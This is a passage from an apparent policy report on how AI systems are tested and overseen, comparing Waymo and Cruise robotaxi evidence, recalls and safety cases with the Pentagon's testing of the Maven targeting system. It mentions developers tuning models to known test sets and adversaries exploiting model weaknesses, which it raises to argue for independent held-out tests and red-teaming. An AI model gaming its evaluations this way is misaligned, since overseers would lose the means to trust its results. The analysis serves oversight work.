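Central Command's staff may instead have trusted the target database because it was official, whatever software displayed it. Officers relied on official target records long before Maven, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. A test could compare staff who planned strikes from the database alone with staff who saw the same entries in Maven. If the first group questioned old entries more often, the display would be partly to blame. Without such a comparison, the leaked finding makes it plausible that the display increased staff's confidence, but doesn't establish it.

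### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

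These changes address the error that mattered at Minab. Public sources are well suited to this because a school tends to appear on maps and in local news, even if the base next door is secret. These changes are a better use of AI than producing a list faster, because the software directs people's attention to doubtful cases.

The flags will still be useful only if people have time to follow them up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a force has 10,000 planned targets and that ten have become civilian sites since anyone last checked. The software flags eight of those ten and also, wrongly, 5 per cent of the rest. Analysts then have about 508 flags to examine, of which eight are correct. At 20 minutes each, the work takes about 170 hours, or seven desks staffed around the clock for one day, which is a small effort to save eight buildings full of people. But an analyst will dismiss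 about 60 false alarms for every correct flag. If she is short of time or her superiors want the list cleared, she may start to dismiss flags without looking at them.

The other two sites have no flag. Before the changes, a careful officer might have checked one of them because she knew that the records were old. Now she may take the lack of a warning to mean that the software has checked it for her, and make an error of omission by not checking it herself. A rule that someone must confirm the current use of every building, flagged or not, would guard against this but would take many more hours.

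Prioritizing targets could reduce those hours. If reviewers spent an hour on each of the 150 targets near homes or schools in a list of 1,000, and five minutes on each of the others, they would need about 221 hours instead of 333. But they would have to sort the targets using a source other than the target database, such as a public map. The database entry for Minab described the school itself as military, so reviewers who relied on it to sort targets could have given the school only five minutes.

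Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an old entry and an analyst removes the site from today's list, the entry stays wrong until someone changes it in the database. Until then, any other system or headquarters that draws on the database can recommend the same building again. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded the change in a tool that the target database couldn't read. A flag in Maven could also fail to reach the database unless a particular person has the job of entering it there and the time to do it.

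## How self-driving cars are tested, and what the evidence is worth

Central Command overhauled Maven only after the strike at Minab. Companies that build self-driving cars also learn from accidents, but they have more ways to look for failures beforehand. American regulators also publish far more about self-driving cars' failures than the Pentagon does about Maven's. Like Maven, self-driving cars rely on opaque models, so trust in them has to come mostly from tests and results. Every kind of test leaves something out, and the companies that run most of the tests want to pass them.

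### Where the car may drive

A developer starts by stating the conditions the car has to handle, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs robotaxis that drive themselves without supervision inside such a domain. No car can yet drive itself under all conditions, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers.

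Some limits are easy to enforce. If the domain excludes a bridge, the software never plans a route over it. Rain and roadworks are harder because they can appear mid-trip, and the car then has to recognise that it has reached a limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, says that on faster roads a Waymo could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop.

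Waymo had no full remedy at first, so it restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive. By 20 April 2026 it had tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps, according to NHTSA. A company can make such changes within days, without repairing the software, but it then depends on weather forecasts to keep its cars away from floods.

### Simulation and closed tracks

Simulation lets engineers study dangerous events without waiting for them to happen. Engineers record what a car's sensors detected on a real drive, rebuild the scene in software and change it. A van that cut in 20 metres ahead can cut in at 10 metres, or on a wet road. Suppose vans cut in that sharply once every million miles, and the simulated car crashes in 20 of 10,000 such cases. These events would cause one crash every 500 million miles, a rate too low for any test fleet to measure on the road.

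Either number could be wrong, though. Vans may cut in more often in a new city, and simulated drivers may brake sooner than real ones. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however dangerous.

Tests on closed tracks use the real car, with dummies for pedestrians and professional drivers for traffic. They reveal faults that a simulator can miss, such as sensors dazzled by low sun. But a track team can stage only a small number of scenes, and a developer who knows the list can tune the car to pass. The UN forum that writes international vehicle rules has developed an assessment method that combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. Combining methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Track results also give engineers a way to check a simulator, which makes it more trustworthy.

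### The person in the driver's seat

Developers begin tests on public roads with a safety driver, who takes over if the software makes a mistake. California has required companies to report how often these takeovers, called disengagements, happened. Newspapers could easily rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Miles per disengagement, the average distance a car drives before its driver takes over, depends heavily on the instructions that drivers receive. Suppose two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they do so ten times. The second company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first only 1,000, although the second company's cars are no better and its testing is more dangerous. A company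 can also improve its figure by choosing quieter roads. The measure stops working once a company removes the driver, because nobody is there to take over.

Disengagements are more useful to engineers than to the public. Kalra and Paddock explain in their RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that developers can work out afterwards what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Ten disengagements that each prevented a crash are a much worse sign than 100 that prevented nothing.

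The method also assumes that the safety driver is watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. When the software recognised an emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless hard braking.

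The safety driver was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

People tend to stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that rarely fails, a problem Bainbridge described, so better software can improve safety less than it seems to. Suppose the driver needs to take over once every 1,000 miles and misses 5 per cent of those moments. Every 20,000 miles, there is one emergency that neither the software nor the driver handles. If the software becomes ten times better but the driver, now bored, misses 30 per cent, there is one about every 33,000 miles, so the car and driver together are only about 1.7 times safer. A developer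 who relies on a safety driver therefore needs evidence about the driver's attention as well as the software.

### How many miles would be enough

The most direct test would be to let the cars drive and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far they would have to go. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which is 0.0000000109 per mile. Suppose a driverless car is exactly that dangerous. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of getting through n miles is that number multiplied by itself n times. The car has to go far enough for a clean record to be unlikely unless it is safer than that. By the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, unlikely means a chance of 5 per cent:

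(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. The same calculation gives much shorter distances for more common events.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
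|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test that counts injuries gets a result about 70 times sooner. But a car could be good at avoiding minor injuries and bad at avoiding the rare, fast collisions that kill people.

These distances are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. A car as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths in 275 million miles and would fail the test 95 per cent of the time. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death over that distance. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need to observe 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate similar to the human one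 to within 20 per cent.

Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and puts the required distance at 291 million miles. At 50 per cent confidence, a standard the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance would fall to 67 million miles. RAND also estimated that showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles, and Volvo and the driving-technology company Mobileye produced similarly large estimates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that all three relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with ten fatal crashes or fewer. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above and doesn't use the bell curve.

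A more serious problem is that the formula counts every mile the same. A developer changes its software many times in 275 million miles, and miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only if the update made nothing worse. Cars may also drive most of those miles in sunshine. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety before release with test miles alone, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever they do.

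### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the Google project that became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, which was too little data to support any conclusion about injuries. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to the company. That distance is ample for conclusions about injuries, but even a record without a death would have fallen just short of RAND's test, because human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 national rate.

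| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,024. Luck might account for a difference of 25 or 30 crashes either way, but not 841. The last row is less certain because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, although the benchmark predicts 58.

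The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against a predicted 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against a predicted 169. The improvement in rear-end crashes was smaller, presumably because a carefully driven car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do less about an inattentive driver behind.

### Building the human benchmark

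Nobody has a figure for how often people would have crashed on the same trips, so Waymo's researchers estimate one. They use police crash records and official estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They then make three adjustments, each of which could make the estimate misleading if done badly.

A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles involved in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo counts every Waymo vehicle that crashes, so it has to compare its rate with the rate at which human-driven vehicles crash. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

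The second adjustment is for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the adjustment accounts for about 328 of the 1,024 predicted crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The unreported share may differ from city to city, but no plausible value would eliminate the advantage. The airbag comparison uses no such adjustment and also shows an 82 per cent reduction.

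The third adjustment allows for where the cars drive. Suppose people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 30 per cent of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If robotaxis do 80 per cent of their driving downtown, people who divided their driving the same way would average 5.2. A robotaxi fleet with one crash per million miles would have 69 per cent fewer than the first average and 81 per cent fewer than the second. The second comparison is fairer, although it also makes the company look better. Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

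Much of the difference between cities comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rates differ much more, at 6.71 and 2.49, so Waymo's reductions are 90 and 65 per cent. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the software drove far better in San Francisco.

### What critics say of the comparison

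The most obvious objection is that Waymo evaluates its own cars, using methods its researchers choose, and benefits from the result. But peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. An outside check is better, and IIHS provided one in July 2026 using data from 2021 to 2024.

To account for unreported crashes, IIHS researchers removed from the companies' reports those that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, rather than adding crashes to the human total. They kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes, in about 50 million miles. That was 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had. The reduction for injury crashes was 81 per cent, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

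This is good evidence that Waymo's main result isn't a product of the company's choice of method. But across all police-reportable crashes, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure doesn't contradict Waymo's 90 per cent, which covers only injury crashes and a longer period, but the difference shows how much the result depends on what researchers count. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

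Goodall (2021) objects to using the average human crash rate as the standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. A car that matches the average is therefore "somewhere between drunk and sober". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. In an invented example where impaired and distracted people do 10 per cent of the driving and have half of the injury crashes, everyone else crashes at about 56 per cent of the average rate. Waymo, at 18 per cent of the average, would still have an injury crash rate about 68 per cent lower than theirs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard than the average, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

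Quartz (2026) reports another criticism, made by analysts, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow. The comparison therefore supports a strong claim about city streets in mild climates, but provides very little evidence about rural roads in winter. It also doesn't measure how much safer the cars are on freeways, which the benchmark excludes.

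### What Cruise left out of its reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but not how many miles those systems drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but other companies don't, and a crash count means little without it. IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. IIHS's Waymo results imply that people have about four such crashes per million miles. Zoox's crash rate would therefore be two and a half times the human rate if it had driven 1 million miles, but a quarter of the human rate if it had driven 10 million.

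Crash reports also have to be truthful, and in 2023 Cruise gave regulators reason to doubt that its reports were. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the company had shown it only the part of the video before the car moved again. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, in some cases over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000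 fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise might have survived if it had described the second honestly. By leaving out the worst part, Cruise gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else it had told them, including reports they couldn't check. Britain's 2024 act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. Such a law doesn't make reports easier to verify, but it gives the people who sign them a strong personal reason to make them complete.

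### Waymo's freeway ban

Developers usually release their cars in stages, so that early mistakes affect few people and the developer can correct them before expanding. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads before it offers rides in a new place. Its cars had driven on California's freeways for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

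Problems with roadworks appeared the following spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, after driving past signs that the ramps were closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving and decided on a recall, which it carried out through a software update. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow down when in doubt. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all of its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

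On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard" to the public, citing the danger to construction workers. The DMV noted that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no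 date for a decision.

The incidents at the freeway closures don't appear in Waymo's crash rates because nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. A robotaxi that blocks a junction during a power cut doesn't appear in them either. Crash rates are a poor guide to a hazard that, by luck, hasn't yet caused a crash. If the DMV had relied on them, it would have had to wait for a crash that might have killed a construction worker.

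The dates also show how hard it is to tell whether a repair has worked. Three bursts of incidents in under six weeks led to the recall, and only one more followed in the roughly 19 weeks after freeway driving resumed, going by the cases regulators have published. The update may have made such mistakes rarer, but the recall report also lists no entries from the first five months of public freeway rides, so the drop could have happened without any improvement in the software.

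Fifteen of the 16 entries happened in groups on three days, as one might expect when cars with identical software reach the same confusing closure. RAND's formula assumes that failures are independent. When failures cluster, a long record without any is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the fleet may not yet have met another closure of that kind.

The ban seems proportionate. It removes Waymo's cars from freeways, where the evidence is weakest, and leaves them on city streets, where the evidence is strong. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Because of the ban, some passengers will travel in human-driven cars instead, which may be more dangerous, but Waymo's published comparison can't show that they are more dangerous on freeways.

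### When a fix does not hold

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer until something briefly hid them from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

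School buses have caused a longer-running problem. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. As in one of the freeway faults, where the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, a sensible aim overrode a more important one. A developer could test each aim separately and find nothing wrong, so tests have to include scenes in which the aims conflict.

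In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. That doesn't show that the update failed, because the cars may have driven many more miles after it. If there were 10 violations in the 5 million miles before an update and 20 in the 40 million miles after it, two-thirds would have happened afterwards even though the rate had fallen by three-quarters. To compare the rates, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. Even if the rate fell, they would be right to find it unacceptable, since a driver who passes a stopped bus may hit a child.

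Recalls are some of the most useful evidence about driverless cars because they record the fault, the dates and the repair. A regulator can then check whether the same fault returns, as California's regulator did. However, recalls can also make a company look less safe than a competitor that reports nothing.

### Safety cases

No single test shows that a car is safe enough to release, so developers combine test results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists matters that a developer has to address and requires evidence for each claim, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests.

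A much-simplified safety case for roadworks might run as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car does not enter closed freeway lanes |
| Argument | It recognises cones and signs, has a map of planned closures, and slows down and asks for remote help if unsure |
| Evidence | Results from 1,000 simulated closures, 50 on a track and 200 on real roads with a safety driver |
| Assumption | Real closures resemble the ones in the tests |
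| Warning sign | Any entry into a closed lane after release |

An assessor could challenge any row, for example by asking who chose the simulated closures, whether any had widely spaced cones, and what happens if road crews close a lane that isn't on the map. The row for assumptions is often the most valuable, because it shows people where to look when something goes wrong. The measures in the last row make it possible to refute the argument. Under UL 4600, developers should keep monitoring such measures so that the safety case stays in use after it is written.

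Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough, and treats crash statistics as a later check on that process. This is the right order, because the statistics come too late to protect the first passengers. But the public can see the statistics much more easily than the full safety argument. The November incidents refuted at least one claim in that argument, that the June update had dealt with construction zones. One such failure doesn't discredit a whole safety case, but an assessor should recheck other claims that rest on the same simulator or assumptions.

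Safety cases are also prone to bias. The people who write them work for the company that wants to launch the car, and someone who sets out to argue that a car is safe will notice supporting evidence more readily than gaps. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment for this reason. The assessor needs the authority to reject a safety case, and the time and technical knowledge to do so with confidence.

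### What happened to public trust

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In late 2017, 63 per cent said yes. In April 2018, weeks after Uber's car killed Herzberg, the figure was 73 per cent. A driver had also died that March while using Tesla's driver-assistance system, so the Uber crash may not account for the whole rise.

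Later figures fit this pattern less well. Fear of self-driving cars rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash. It was 66 per cent in early 2024, after the crash and the scandal that followed, and 61 per cent in 2025. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding, but Americans in general barely changed their minds, perhaps because most people outside San Francisco had never heard of the company. The regulators reacted far more strongly, and had better reason to, because they had relied on Cruise's word.

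These surveys cover self-driving cars in general, so they can't show whether people distinguish between a company with 271 million driverless miles and one that has just started. They also don't show how many people who are afraid would still take a robotaxi home if it were the cheapest ride.

Most people learn about the cars from videos, which are a skewed sample. Millions of people can watch a frightening trip, but no video can show the 841 injury crashes that, by Waymo's estimate, didn't happen. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* quotes a passenger who thought that they and their fiancée were about to die when their Waymo drove through the cones of a construction closure and sped up.

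The passenger had good reason to distrust the car near roadworks, and the DMV's findings support that distrust. But the experience was much weaker evidence about how the car drives on city streets. A general question about trust in self-driving cars covers both settings, so a fall in reported trust could mean that people had learned something true about freeways and applied it to city streets, where the cars have a far better record.

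## How military AI is tested, and which lessons from cars apply

Armed forces test software in simulators and on closed ranges, much as car companies do. The US military also has an official testing office, which Congress set up in 1983 to find out whether weapons work before troops depend on them. American regulators, by contrast, allow self-driving software on the road without testing it themselves. But armed forces cannot test a targeting model against a real enemy before a war starts, and the US testing office has lost much of its staff since 2025.

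### Who tests and who signs

Developmental testing shows engineers whether a system meets its specification. Operational testing shows whether ordinary troops can do their job with it in conditions close to combat. A model that labels vehicles correctly in the laboratory could pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing if its labels take too long to reach a unit with a weak radio link.

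The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI operationally. Together with Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, it gives roughly this chain of approval for a large programme.

| Step | Who does the work | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Programme manager and contractor | The under secretary for research and engineering approves the test strategy |
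| Operational testing | The service's own test agency | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans, if the programme is on the director's oversight list |
| Purchase and fielding | Programme manager | The official who takes the programme's main decisions |
| Extra reviews for autonomous weapons | The service that wants the weapon | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding |

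The manual's best protection is a set of test data that the developer never sees. The developer trains a model on some examples, tunes it on others and shares a third set with the testers. The testers keep an independent set that shares no examples with the others and includes unfamiliar scenes and faulty inputs. Without this independent set, a developer could tune the model to the test, as a car company could if it knew the list of track scenes. Testers also have to attack the system, for example by corrupting its data or trying to deceive it.

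A language model that recommends targets can fall outside both the manual and the directive. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quote the directive's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If an officer has to approve each strike, the software doesn't meet that definition, however little the officer checks. The manual covers decision-support software, but its December 2024 text excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. General rules still require testing, but testers had no AI-specific procedure for language models at about the time Claude was added to Maven.

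*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update. Britain's 2024 directive on AI, JSP 936, is broader. It covers AI throughout defence, so a decision-support system can't fall outside it as easily, and it requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI. However, that officer belongs to the organisation that wants to use the system, whereas the American test director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary.

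### The test office since 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test director's office to cut its civilian posts to 30 and end its contractor support. Sources give different figures for the office's size before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised posts. A breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, adds up to 89, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilian staff. The office was back up to 45 posts by January 2026, 36 to 55 per cent of its earlier size.

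The office also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had merged or cancelled others. Even so, by GAO's breakdown, the number of programmes per post rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. Staff told GAO that they were covering kinds of warfare they didn't know well, and they lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor stopped work. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, which probably held much of its AI expertise.

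Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he later said of his wider reforms. His argument has merit because soldiers can die waiting for a tool that testers are still examining. GAO also found no case of a faulty system reaching troops, only a greater risk of undocumented faults. But the lack of documented cases is not very reassuring if there are too few testers to document faults.

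Outsiders can now check less for themselves. By the end of July 2026, the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also describes the removal.

The Pentagon has shortened the time available for testing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January strategy that requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. A new board can waive any testing requirement that isn't in statute. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI, but it neither assigned an office to ensure this nor funded the work. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but object that the Pentagon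 has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

### Three thousand trials without an error

Suppose a commander wants evidence that a model mislabels fewer than one civilian building in 1,000 as military. The formula that gave 275 million miles for cars also gives the number of trials, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in place of the death rate per mile:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without an error would rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The number of error-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out.

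| Trials without an error | Error rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 60 | Above 4.9% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

A single error raises the number of trials required from 3,000 to about 4,740, and two errors raise it to about 6,290. Even a model that errs once in 2,000 trials, half the error rate the commander allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

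A computer can label 3,000 stored pictures quickly, but someone has to establish what each one shows. All 3,000 must be of civilian buildings, because a picture of a tank provides no evidence about this kind of error. Even 60 trials with a crew on a live range may be expensive, and 60 trials without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of 4 per cent.

Stored pictures also tend to come in batches. Suppose the 3,000 pictures come from 30 flights, 100 from each. Pictures from one flight share the same light, sensor and terrain, so the model is likely to get many of them right or wrong together. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each batch and r measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.2, the divisor is 20.8 and the 3,000 pictures count as only about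 144 independent trials. A perfect score would then rule out only error rates above about 2 per cent, which is 20 times the commander's limit.

### Enemies and updates

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Suppose a model misses one in 2,000 uncovered vehicles but one in five of those under wet netting. If only 0.2 per cent of the test vehicles have netting, the average error rate is about 0.09 per cent, and the model meets a standard of one error in 1,000 vehicles. If an enemy learns of the weakness and covers half his vehicles, the error rate rises to about 10 per cent, more than 100 times the rate in the trials, even though the model has not changed.

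Car companies also sometimes test in the wrong mix of conditions, but an enemy, unlike a pedestrian, may study a model's weaknesses and change its appearance to exploit them. A military test report should therefore give the error rate in each important condition as well as the average. The most informative figure may be the error rate in the worst conditions that an enemy could create cheaply. Testers can look for those conditions by hiring a team to fool the model, though a real enemy may think of something the team did not.

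Updates also weaken the evidence, as they do for cars. Suppose testers judge that each old trial should count as half a trial after each update. A record of 3,000 trials without an error then counts as 1,500 after one update and 750 after two. If they add 500 new trials after each update, the total settles at about 1,000, enough to rule out only error rates above 0.3 per cent. To stay at 3,000, they would need 1,500 new trials per update, or 50 a day if a new model arrives every 30 days.

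Testers can save work by running the new version on all the old cases and examining only the answers that changed. If 40 out of 3,000 answers differ, people need to check only those 40. This catches new mistakes in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, and each reuse gives developers another chance to learn what is in the test. The manual therefore has testers enlarge the independent set over time. It also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger a retest after fielding, and testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

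### Which car methods carry over

The practice of stating a system's operating conditions carries over well from cars. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that commanders examine a system's scope, the data behind its conclusions and how people will use it. They would then authorise it for a particular time, place and purpose, and withdraw it if conditions changed. The statement must also specify the user. In CSET's example, a trained intelligence officer can use a language model that summarises reports, but a senior commander shouldn't, because she may lack the background to notice an error or a missing warning sign.

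Operating limits are harder to enforce in war than on the road. Waymo can suspend its service when a storm is coming, but a unit under attack in snow may have to choose between a model that hasn't been tested in snow and no model at all, so the unit needs to have practised working without one.

Staged release is also useful if the stages are ordered by how much harm an error could do. A force might let a model search footage, then suggest supply routes, and only much later recommend targets. Success with supply routes is weak evidence that a model can recommend targets well, so each stage needs its own test. The 30-day rule needn't prevent this if the Pentagon uses new models for office work at first and keeps the tested version for targeting.

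Incident reporting would suit armed forces because many units already have safety officers who report accidents. CSET proposes that responsible-AI officers report AI errors in the same way, and that the military keep these reports in a central repository that operators and researchers could search. The repository would need to record how often people used each system, just as crash reports need to be paired with mileage.

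Secrecy is an obstacle to publishing reports of failures, because an enemy who learned that a model misses launchers under netting could use netting to hide them. CSET's proposal would make at least some reports public, and the military could share the rest with cleared users, allies and congressional staff. Somebody outside the unit must see them, because secrecy also protects people who want to hide a failure, as Cruise tried to do. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal to have the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

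An independent regulator is the hardest of these to reproduce. California's DMV could take Waymo off the freeways because it has no robotaxis of its own to protect. The Pentagon buys, uses and judges its own systems. Its test director can tell Congress that something doesn't work, but other officials decide whether to field it. Congress could strengthen the director's position without creating a new agency. GAO suggests that lawmakers consider explicitly adding fast-track programmes to the duties of the director's office, which oversaw only 15 of about 110 in February 2026. It also suggests that they consider helping the Pentagon build its own store of test data.

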